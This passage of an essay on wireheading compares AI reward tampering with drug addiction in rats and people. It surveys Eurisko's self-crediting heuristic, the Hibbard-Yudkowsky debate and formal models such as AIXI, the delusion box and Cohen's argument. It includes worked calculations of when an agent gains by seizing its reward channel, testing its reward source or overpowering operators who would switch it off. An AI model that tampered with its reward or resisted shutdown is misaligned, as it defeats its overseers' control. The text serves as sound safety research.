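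*From concepts to treatment*, a 2022 dialogue between an animal researcher and a clinician, assesses Rat Park more favorably. The researcher accepts that the study had biases but says that many better-controlled studies have since confirmed its general point that animals take less of a drug when they have a worthwhile alternative. On this view, there is still no satisfying evidence that any animal has completely lost control over its drug use, because in most experiments the animals had nothing else to do.

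Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose eight times a day between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that gave 20 seconds of water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. About 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not change this. Some rats had cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks and increased their intake from about 7 to 26 milligrams, but they still preferred saccharin.

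Company can also compete with drugs. Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats press a lever either for a drug or to open a door and spend time with another rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an account by NIDA, the US drug research institute that ran the study, reports that the rats chose company more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. Choosing company also affected later craving. Rats that had only lost access to methamphetamine pressed the lever for it more often after 45 days than after one day. Females went from about 25 to 38 presses in half an hour, and males from about 15 to 32. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no significant increase. The team's paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), found the same protection across different drugs and doses, but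 the protection was weaker when the rat had to wait for its companion.

Animals sometimes choose a drug over company, or even over food. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, a 2022 study, rats chose alcohol almost every time, whether the companion was a cagemate or a stranger and whether or not the rats had been living alone. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, a 2012 review, describes monkeys that could get food only by choosing it over cocaine. They took cocaine almost every time for eight days while losing 6–10% of their body weight.

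Lee Robins's study of US soldiers who had used heroin in Vietnam is a human counterpart to these experiments. She followed the men after they returned in the early 1970s and found that most of those who had been addicted there did not become addicted again at home. They had left behind both a cheap, plentiful supply of heroin and the surroundings they associated with taking it. Surroundings seem to matter a good deal. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. Robins's study shows that heroin addiction need not be permanent, though it can't show whether the change in supply or in surroundings helped the soldiers more.

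How strongly a drug attracts an individual thus depends on the drug, the individual and the available alternatives. Writers who compare AI with opioid users rarely mention this, and they use the comparison to make at least three different points.

### A drug as a way round the work

The analogy is sometimes used to show that a drug can give the reward without the activity that the reward was meant to encourage. Dopamine normally helps an animal learn to find food and companions, and an electrode or a dose of heroin raises it without either. In a study of rats, *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), researchers artificially activated the neurons that had responded to contact with young rats, and the animals would work for that activation alone.

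On this reading, an AI would tamper with its reward, as the engagement chatbot would if it edited its log and stopped talking to anyone. The electrode experiments also suggest that this is most likely after an AI has already been rewarded for tampering. Olds's rats began to search for the pedal after the first shock, and had not worked out in advance that a current in the hypothalamus would be rewarding. By analogy, a chatbot that happened to alter its log during training, and got a high reward for it, would become more likely to do so again. A chatbot that never had the opportunity would not have learned from experience that altering the log brings reward.

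The main weakness of the comparison is that a trained network may have no reward channel when people use it. A rat's dopamine system guides both its learning and its current behavior throughout its life, whereas a typical chatbot receives reward only during training. A system that goes on learning from its users is closer to the rat. A system whose weights are fixed after training might still have learned to care about the log as a thing in the world, but that is a claim about what training produces, and rats with electrodes are poor evidence for it.

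Tolerance doesn't carry over to an AI either. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept trying to increase the current, but a reward of a million counts as a million however often a computer records it. An AI might want a larger number for other reasons, but not because the old one had stopped working.

The possible lack of competing drives is more worrying. Rats gave up cocaine because they also wanted sweet water or company, and even the rat that pressed for 26 hours eventually slept. A system trained only to raise one number might have nothing comparable to draw it away from its reward, and then the reassuring results from choice experiments would not apply to it. Real chatbots are trained on many things besides engagement, so they may have something like competing preferences, but nobody knows whether these would be strong enough to draw them away.

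### A drug as a better fit

Another way to use the comparison is to treat the drug as a supernormal stimulus. Morphine activates opioid receptors more strongly or for longer than the body's own opioids usually do. The receptor is still working normally, but on a substance that was rarely or never present when it evolved.

Saccharin may be a better example than heroin. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that mammals' sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, so today's intensely sweet foods produce an abnormally strong reward signal. If so, most of the rats that turned down cocaine were choosing between two artificial pleasures, rather than a natural one and an artificial one, and they preferred a sweetener with no calories.

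For AI, this reading predicts goal misgeneralisation, as with the garbled strings that set off Mink's internal detector, rather than tampering. Such a system would not need a reward channel while in use, so the most serious objection to the electrode comparison does not apply. Its plans might still leave people out, because they would be the equivalent of ordinary food.

The weak point is the inference that a network will try to get more of some odd input because it responds very strongly to it. Even in animals, liking something and seeking it can occur separately, since the rats without dopamine still showed clear signs of liking sugar but did nothing to obtain it. A chatbot might likewise have a strong internal response to garbled text and no tendency to seek it out. That would depend on whether training had connected the response to the chatbot's choices, which might happen if it learned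 to plan conversations by predicting how well they would go.

Developers can also retrain a network when they find an input that fools it, whereas nobody could redesign the human opioid receptor after the discovery of morphine.

### Refusing the drug

The comparison with opioids also gives a reason to think an AI might not take its reward directly. Many people who have never tried heroin could probably get some, but they refuse because they expect that taking it often enough would make them want it intensely. They judge the future addict's life by what they want now, such as keeping a job or looking after their children, and by that standard it looks terrible. An AI that judged its options in the same way might decline to tamper with its reward, or with the part of itself that decides what to pursue. A formal version of this argument depends on the agent evaluating the future by its present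 goals.

Human experience gives it only partial support. People are much better at refusing a drug they have never taken than one they already crave. Portenoy's patient wanted others to restrict her access to the stimulator, so she kept some of her judgement, but only for short periods. Robinson and Berridge describe urges that can persist "despite a sincere desire to quit". An AI need not have this weakness, since it need not have a separate wanting system that can overpower its plans. But it might also have no opportunity to refuse. A person can decline the first dose, whereas training adjusts a network's weights without its consent, and what the network would have preferred beforehand may be gone by the time it can object.

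People also refuse heroin for the sake of other things they care about, and an AI that wanted only a high reward would have no such reason to refuse a higher one. A tendency to refuse would also do little to stop a system from pursuing a supernormal stimulus. Many people who would never use heroin drink diet soda every day, because they like sweetness and do not think that enjoying it without sugar betrays anything they care about. A chatbot that had come to like the signs of an engaged user might view artificial users the same way, and could then stay faithful to its present goals without needing people.

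## How the wireheading argument entered AI

Larry Niven, an American science-fiction writer, coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. His stories mention the rat experiments of Olds and Milner and imagine people doing the same to themselves, using an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre. His wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven added to the laboratory work a person who knows what the wire does and wants it anyway. His addicts are all human, though, and the first well-known case in a machine came from a research program at Stanford University.

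### A rule that took the credit

Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. The program searched for new ideas in fields such as number theory and chip design, and for new heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding such ideas. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth, with a maximum of 1,000. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a heuristic, H59, that quickly reached 999, although nobody could see what was so good about it. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson wrote that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat".

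Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small amount of code from modification by the rest of the program. Eurisko produced new rules by altering old ones, and H59 scored well because it happened to claim credit, without any planning. In the terms used here, H59 tampered with an input to its reward.

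Eurisko was also good at specification gaming. In 1981 it designed the winning fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, whereas H59 had raised its score without contributing anything.

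### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, brought human feelings into the argument in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He proposed that developers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. Today we would call the recogniser a reward model. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, and one that wanted human company might force itself on people who wished to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it, which is similar to rewarding a chatbot for engagement.

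Hibbard's mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's objection that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy such a recogniser, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky thought the design would seem to work until the AI had the physical power to replace people. Hibbard answered that any truly intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that this model would connect happiness with friends, freedom and a loving family, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He gave the example of a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and becomes more richly attached to her as it learns. He also wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had no wish to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

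By 2006, in a draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. In another reply, which Yudkowsky later quoted, Hibbard predicted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that even a million training examples might not rule out every tiny face the AI could build, and that if they did, the AI would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could make.

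Hibbard had a fair point about crude smiley faces, since a good recogniser could learn to reject them. His appeal to the AI's general intelligence is less convincing. He described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If a hard-wired recogniser supplies the motives, a better understanding of people improves only the means. The AI could know that a mannequin feels nothing and still build it for the reward. In 2004 Hibbard had revised the design so that people's expressions of agreement would help train the recogniser. That would correct some mistakes, but a powerful machine might find ways to obtain people's agreement too.

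### Counterfeit utility

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption, which is a reason to expect them not to wirehead. He called the danger they would guard against counterfeit utility, by analogy with counterfeit money, which makes the forger richer without producing anything that money is supposed to measure.

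Omohundro's example is a chess program whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could wirehead by raising the count. But if it accurately represents what winning a game is, it will predict that raising the count wins no games, giving it a reason to leave the number alone and keep others from changing it. On this view, more intelligence makes wireheading less likely. The argument depends on the program's goal being to win games rather than to have a high count. Papers from 2011 on, including Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), examined this difference mathematically.

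Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the problem in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014). He concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people believe that such machines would choose not to do it. Among the many ways he lists that it could happen, a machine might trigger its own reward, replace its goal with an easier one, live in a simulation where its task looks finished, or alter people so that they are pleased with the world as it is.

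Yampolskiy also finds problems with the proposed remedies. Putting the reward function out of reach, as Lenat did, would probably work for machines less capable than people, but a superintelligence might break the protection, get someone else to break it, or put pressure on its designers. Another proposal would let a machine edit its reward function but restore the original after a short time. The machine could keep making temporary edits.

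The evidence behind the survey was thin. Yampolskiy had only two real examples of machine wireheading, both from Eurisko. One was H59. The other was a series of nights on which the program began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. He also writes that Olds and Milner's rats gave up sleep, food and water entirely for self-stimulation and died early as a result. Olds's own results were less extreme, and The Next Web (2021) notes that no rats died in the original experiments.

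### From philosophy to engineering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave some of these outcomes clearer names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. If its goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and if its goal is to make them happy, it might put electrodes in their brains. He uses "wireheading" to mean that an AI motivated by reward seizes control of the reward mechanism once it is powerful enough.

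Bostrom treats wireheading as a special case of perverse instantiation, but the separate name is useful because its consequences for people differ. An AI that triggers its own reward signal doesn't need human brains, as an AI that stimulates them would. Bostrom also argued that a wireheading AI might still have uses for the resources people live on.

In 2015 Scott Alexander brought the argument to readers outside the field with a blog essay on why AI safety research should start early. Wireheading was the first of his three examples. He began with patients who pressed a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate their brains, and ended with an AI built to cure cancer. The AI finds the part of itself that records how much cancer it has cured, sets the record to the highest number its memory can hold, and then looks for more memory. Alexander stressed that the problem might appear without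 warning, because an AI about as intelligent as a dog could not reach its own reward mechanism, so we could learn little about a superintelligence from its good behaviour.

Alexander's cancer AI is much like Omohundro's chess program. If it wants to cure cancer, changing the record achieves nothing. His story requires that training has made the AI want a high number in the record. Alexander assumes this without argument when he presents the problem as a flaw in any mind that runs on reinforcement learning.

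*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, made wireheading look more like an engineering problem. In their main example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up or switch off its own vision. They treated wireheading as one form of reward hacking and reasoned that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. They thought such tampering would be especially hard to prevent, and especially worrying when a person provides the reward, because the agent could then gain by coercing that person.

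"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested remedies that ordinary laboratories could test without a superintelligence, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, and leaving deliberate weak points that would alert developers if an agent exploited them. But the paper reported no experiments of its own, and in 2016 there was still very little evidence of a learning system tampering with its reward.

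### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2014) made a fuller version of Hibbard's complaint that the AI in these stories is both brilliant and stupid. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he criticised stories in which an AI built to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet in the stories a machine that proposes it can still be superintelligent.

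Loosemore's main argument is that no coherent intelligence could know that it is fallible and still act as if it were infallible. A superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the programmers tell it that the drip plan is the result of a design error. The story can continue only if the machine answers that it does not care, which would mean acting as if it were infallible. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, adds that a machine able to ignore this contradiction would probably have ignored others throughout its development, and it is hard to see how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

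Loosemore blames the stories on the assumption that an AI would reason with logical statements and maximise a single measure of utility. Nobody had built a generally intelligent system that worked this way. He argues that human brains work by satisfying a great many weak constraints at once, so no single rule can override everything else. He predicts that an AI with the assumed design would recognise that it was unstable and redesign itself to work more like a brain.

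Loosemore also thinks that developers could add code that checks the AI's plans against their intentions. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this without first checking whether they wanted to be rewired. He thinks it would skip the check only if its makers had ranked efficiency above checking, and that they could easily rank efficiency lower.

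### Understanding a purpose and sharing it

One reader of the 2015 essay replied with an example in which programmers tell an AI to maximise benevolence as defined by a piece of code called B001, but really want something else, B002. A superintelligence would notice the difference, but the reader asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would change itself to maximise B002. Bostrom's book similarly argues that an AI may understand what its programmers meant, but care about it only as far as this helps with the goal it already has. The programmers also can't draw on the AI's superior understanding when they first write that goal, because the AI doesn't have it yet.

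Loosemore answered that the reader was repeating the position his essay had refuted. But the question was good, and he did not really answer it. The drip plan conflicts with what the programmers wanted, but it need not conflict with B001. An AI that knows it is fallible has a reason to check whether the drip will work, but not a reason to want something else. Loosemore would be right about an AI that treated its written goal as an imperfect record of its designers' wishes, because their complaints would then be evidence of a mistake. He does not show that intelligence alone would lead an AI to treat its goal that way.

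The reply shows that a machine could understand a purpose without sharing it, but not that developers are likely to build such a machine. B001 is an explicit definition in a program, while today's language models are neural networks with no such line of code. Loosemore's description of motivation spread over many weak constraints fits them rather better. Carlsmith's point that training can draw on concepts learned from human text also gives Loosemore some support, but the sphere-following agent was a neural network too, and it learned the wrong goal.

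Loosemore's objection is mainly about perverse instantiation. An AI that wants a high reward signal does not have to misunderstand happiness or anything else, and it could agree with its programmers that they had wanted something different. His defence also does not cover a chatbot trained only on engagement, because a company that rewards its chatbot only for minutes of conversation has not tried to give it empathy. He told the same reader that he was discussing AIs whose designers had done their best to give them empathy, and he compared leaving empathy out to designing a bridge without trying to make it hold a person's weight.

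## Why an agent that maximises its reward input would seize it

Theorists have studied idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward, to work out what an AI that wanted only a high reward signal would do. Their results clarify what the wireheading argument has to assume, but they apply to perfect planners and do not establish that any neural network plans this way.

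### Hutter's AIXI

The most general of these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its surroundings except that some computer program could reproduce them. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the main idea as replacing the unknown probabilities of the true environment with a universal distribution. This gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate, and more weight to simple ones. At step k, AIXI picks its action aₖ by this formula:

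aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The a's are the agent's actions from step 1 to the last step, m, and the o's and r's are the observations and rewards that come back. A program counts only if it reproduces everything that has happened so far and then produces the particular future being considered. The length of the program in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the program's weight.

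The term (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from the present step to the last. Each Σ to its left averages this total over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each "max" assumes the agent will choose its best action at that later step. "Arg max" picks the action that begins the best plan.

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that AIXI "tries to maximize its total future reward". Each reward r in AIXI's formula is a number that the agent receives, and the formula has no term for users, conversations or the designers' intentions. Suppose the engagement chatbot were AIXI, and its history fitted a program in which the reward is whatever number is in the company's log. If that program predicted that editing the log would bring larger numbers, AIXI would count those numbers in full as reward.

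No other agent can expect more reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this average is also a formal measure of intelligence, with AIXI as its upper limit. By that measure, an agent that seizes its reward channel is not being stupid, which partly answers Loosemore's complaint. But nobody could build AIXI. It is uncomputable because there is no general way to tell whether a program given to U will ever halt (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020).

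### When seizing the channel pays

A much simpler agent illustrates the trade-off. Suppose it has 100 steps left, and its reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Honest service earns 0.6 a step, or 60 in all. The agent could instead spend 10 steps, without reward, trying to seize the reward channel. If it succeeds, it receives 1 at each of the 90 remaining steps. If it fails, its operators switch it off and it receives nothing more. With a 0.8 chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.8 × 90 = 72, so the agent makes it. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward is 90p, which exceeds 60 when p is above two thirds.

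These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the result:

| Version of the example | Honest service | Attempted seizure |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 72 |
| Chance of success is 0.6 | 60 | 54 |
| Only 30 steps are left | 18 | 16 |
| Honest service earns 0.9 a step | 90 | 72 |
| Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| After a failure, the agent can go back to honest work | 60 | 82.8 |

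With the original rewards and probability, the attempt raises the agent's expected total reward only if more than 40 steps are left. An agent that cares mostly about its next few rewards will keep serving people, as will one that already receives nearly the maximum. Without the threat of being switched off, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt falls from two thirds to one sixth.

Greater ability mainly raises p, the chance of success. An agent that behaves well when that chance is 0.6 tries to seize the channel when it is 0.7, although its goal has not changed. But the example assumes that the agent values the reward number and knows it can seize the channel.

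### The delusion box

A real agent is part of the world and may be able to alter the observations and rewards it receives, whereas AIXI's formula places the agent outside the world. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represent this ability with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box applies the program to the observation coming from the world and passes the result to the agent. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. It stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control of its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out reward.

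Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan like AIXI but value different things. The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1. It does this, at the latest, once it believes the box exists with probability greater than 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. For r̄ = 0.6, that is about 0.71. The real threshold may be lower, because the calculation assumes that if there were no box, the agent would earn a perfect reward by working honestly.

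The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations first show that it has achieved its goal, and gets more the sooner that happens. If faking those observations is quicker than doing the work, it has the box produce the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal. The prediction-seeking agent values correct guesses about its next input, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and blocks out the world, which might surprise it.

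Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. It values ruling out as many candidate worlds as possible, so it learns most from observations it failed to predict. When the agent has written the box's program itself, it can learn little from the output except that it has a box. It can learn more from the world behind the box, which is more complex, but only if it leaves its observations unaltered. Ring and Orseau suggest that this makes a knowledge-seeker the most suitable design for a general AI. They formally claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeker that already knows how its environment works will not use the box consistently. A knowledge-seeker would also be a poor replacement for a chatbot, since it would presumably lose interest in people once it could predict them.

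The goal-seeking agent's behaviour is consistent with Omohundro's example of a chess program that would not fake its wins. Ring and Orseau define the agent's goal entirely by what it observes, whereas the chess program's goal is to win actual games. Some designs for removing the incentive to tamper rely on this difference.

Ring and Orseau also compare their agents with drug users. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to what human drug users do. The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward, so a wireheaded AI need not resemble an addict who can no longer look after himself. It could still see the rest of the world, reason as well as before, and notice people coming to switch it off.

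They present all this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. That assumption is reasonable for a perfect planner that explores widely, but it doesn't explain how a real system would find its own box.

### When the reward an agent sees is wrong

A later model, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), covers sensor faults and badly chosen measures as well as wireheading. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. It adds a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example,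 a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards and followed the best policy.

The first result in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could take any form, no agent can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

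A small example with the chatbot shows why. Suppose it observes a reward of 0.6 for each step of conversation and 1 for each step after it has edited the log. In one possible world, conversation is worth 0.6 and the edited log is worth nothing. In another, the edited log is worth 1, and conversation is worth only 0.4 but registers as 0.6. The observations are identical, so the chatbot has to behave the same way in both worlds. Over 100 steps, constant conversation earns 60 in the first world and 40 in the second, while constant editing earns 0 and 100. The two totals add up to 100 whatever the chatbot does. If it only converses or only edits, it may lose 60 compared with the best policy. Splitting its time equally limits the loss to 30 in either world, which is the best guarantee it can get. The proof of the theorem pairs possible worlds in the same way.

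The mirror-image world seems absurd to us because we know that no company wants a fake log. But the chatbot can't learn this from its reward, so somebody has to build it in or supply it another way.

Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that most of the others offer good rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. In the worst case, with 100 states where corruption is possible, each agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The second agent fails because it can learn a state's reward only while it is in that state, so readings from the kitchen can't reveal that the shower inflates the reading there.

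Richer feedback can solve this problem by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while in another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. If an ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can observe the rewards of both states from either one, and both times it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These values must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong. An agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt, in which case most of the observations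 will be correct.

The guarantee of low regret applies to an agent trying to maximise true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward might learn from the same evidence that the shower reading is false and stand there anyway. The method also requires a limit on how much the agent can corrupt. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that learns human values from stories and finds a state in which every story is about the agent's greatness. A superintelligent chatbot that could rewrite its auditors' reports as well as the log would pose the same problem.

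Where better feedback isn't available, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests that the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than always going to the one with the highest. This helps when there are many good states and few corrupt ones. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06 under the paper's assumptions. That bound is less reassuring for an agent that can create new corrupt states at will.

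### Testing where reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to explain why an agent trained on useful work would come to see its reward as a number in a channel in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Cohen goes through the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument begins with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

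The designers have a perfect measure of what they want, so they cannot have specified the reward badly. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful thought about the reward would solve the problem. He locates the weakness in the physical process that produces any reward, as does "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. In what Cohen calls the distal model, its reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera reads. The two numbers have always been the same, so more ordinary experience will not help the agent choose between the models. It could test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the paper, which would rule out the distal model. The engagement chatbot could run a similar test by altering one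 entry in the log.

The argument that an advanced agent would do this, and then seize the channel, needs six assumptions. The first is that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out within the first few tries what earns reward in each game.

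The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth the reward given up to get it. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.6 per step, thinks there is a 1% chance that the proximal model is right, and expects that it could then raise its reward to 1 per step. A test that takes one step forfeits 0.6. With 1,000 steps left, the discovery would add about 400 in reward, so the expected gain is about 4 and the test is worthwhile, leaving aside any reward lost in the seizure itself. With five steps left, the expected gain is only about 0.02. Cohen writes in a forum comment that an agent with a long horizon would probably try wireheading "just in case", even if it thought the intended interpretation quite a bit more likely.

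Another assumption is that the distal model does not start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one. In AIXI, a model's initial plausibility depends on the length of its program. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and an agent with a few thousand steps left might still test it. If it is 100 bits longer, the test will never be worthwhile. Cohen accepts that the assumption probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory that includes the Earth, a computer and the people who run it. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras for its work can add the proximal hypothesis with little extra program length, and a chatbot that has learned from human text would know a good deal about servers and logs.

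One of the interviewers asked whether designers could show the agent some sheets of paper in training and tell it that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the evidence just as well. He thinks enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

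The agent must also be able to run the test without giving up much reward. A chess program has only about 20 possible moves at a time and could hardly design an experiment on its operators. An agent that can act widely in the world has many more options, and Cohen expects a brilliant one to find a test that sacrifices little reward.

The remaining two assumptions concern human resistance. One is that the agent has some course of action that would secure the channel, and the other is that it can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible. An interviewer suggested that it would be much easier for the agent to change the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down, so the hack alone would not bring lasting reward. This is the same trade-off as in the 100-step example, where a seizure that the operators can reverse is worth very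 little.

### What the critics reject

The main objection is to the assumption that the agent maximises reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing its task without reward. Turner argues that training by reward should not be expected to produce such an agent. An agent that has learned to like pizza, for example, could understand exactly how its reward arrives and still prefer the pizza. It would meet Cohen's requirement about forming hypotheses, but it would gain almost nothing from testing them, because it would act the same way even if the proximal model turned out to be right.

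Cohen thinks part of this dispute is about words. When he says a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, others would say it just wants to win, and he regards these as the same. But an agent that can do many kinds of work has to find out what success means in each new situation. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Even an assistant that cares only about hearing people say "perfect, that's great" could tamper with its microphone. He also asks whether an agent that isn't trying to get reward is likely to get far more of it than any person could.

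His reply is convincing for an agent whose final goal depends on a signal it keeps receiving, but weaker for one that uses such signals only to learn what to do next. A person playing a new game watches the score to work out the rules, but most people wouldn't consider changing the scoreboard a way of playing well. Even great success at earning reward doesn't show that reward is an agent's final goal, since an agent that valued the task itself might be just as successful in training.

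Cohen also regards goal misgeneralisation of the kind seen in the coin-collecting agent as a failure to keep an open mind, and thinks it would limit how capable an agent could become. A more capable agent would try the most plausible goal and switch to another if no reward came. But he acknowledges that the agents in some of these experiments could not do this, because they no longer observed any reward. A chatbot that receives reward only during training is in the same position once people are using it, so it might keep a mistaken goal even if it was good at forming and testing hypotheses.

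The two sides are also partly discussing different systems. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly from the rewards it receives without giving it an explicit model of the world to plan with. AIXI has such a model, and the agent in Cohen's argument needs one to compare explanations of its reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent without an explicit model may still learn one implicitly, so the boundary isn't sharp.

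Everitt and Hutter also warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from results for ideal ones, though they expect agents to get closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent. It seems plausible that their beliefs and plans would improve in this way. It does not follow that they would also come to want their reward signal, because better planning is just as useful to an agent that wants something else, such as pizza.

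## Why an agent that judges by its present goals would not

An agent that values something in the world, rather than the number that measures it, has little reason to fake the number. Suppose the engagement chatbot values real conversations and has time to hold 100 of them. Breaking into the company's log would let it enter whatever it liked, but would use up the time for ten of those conversations.

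| Plan | Real conversations | Number in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | 100 | 100 |
| Break into the log, then stop | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Break into the log, then go back to talking | 90 | 1,000,000 |

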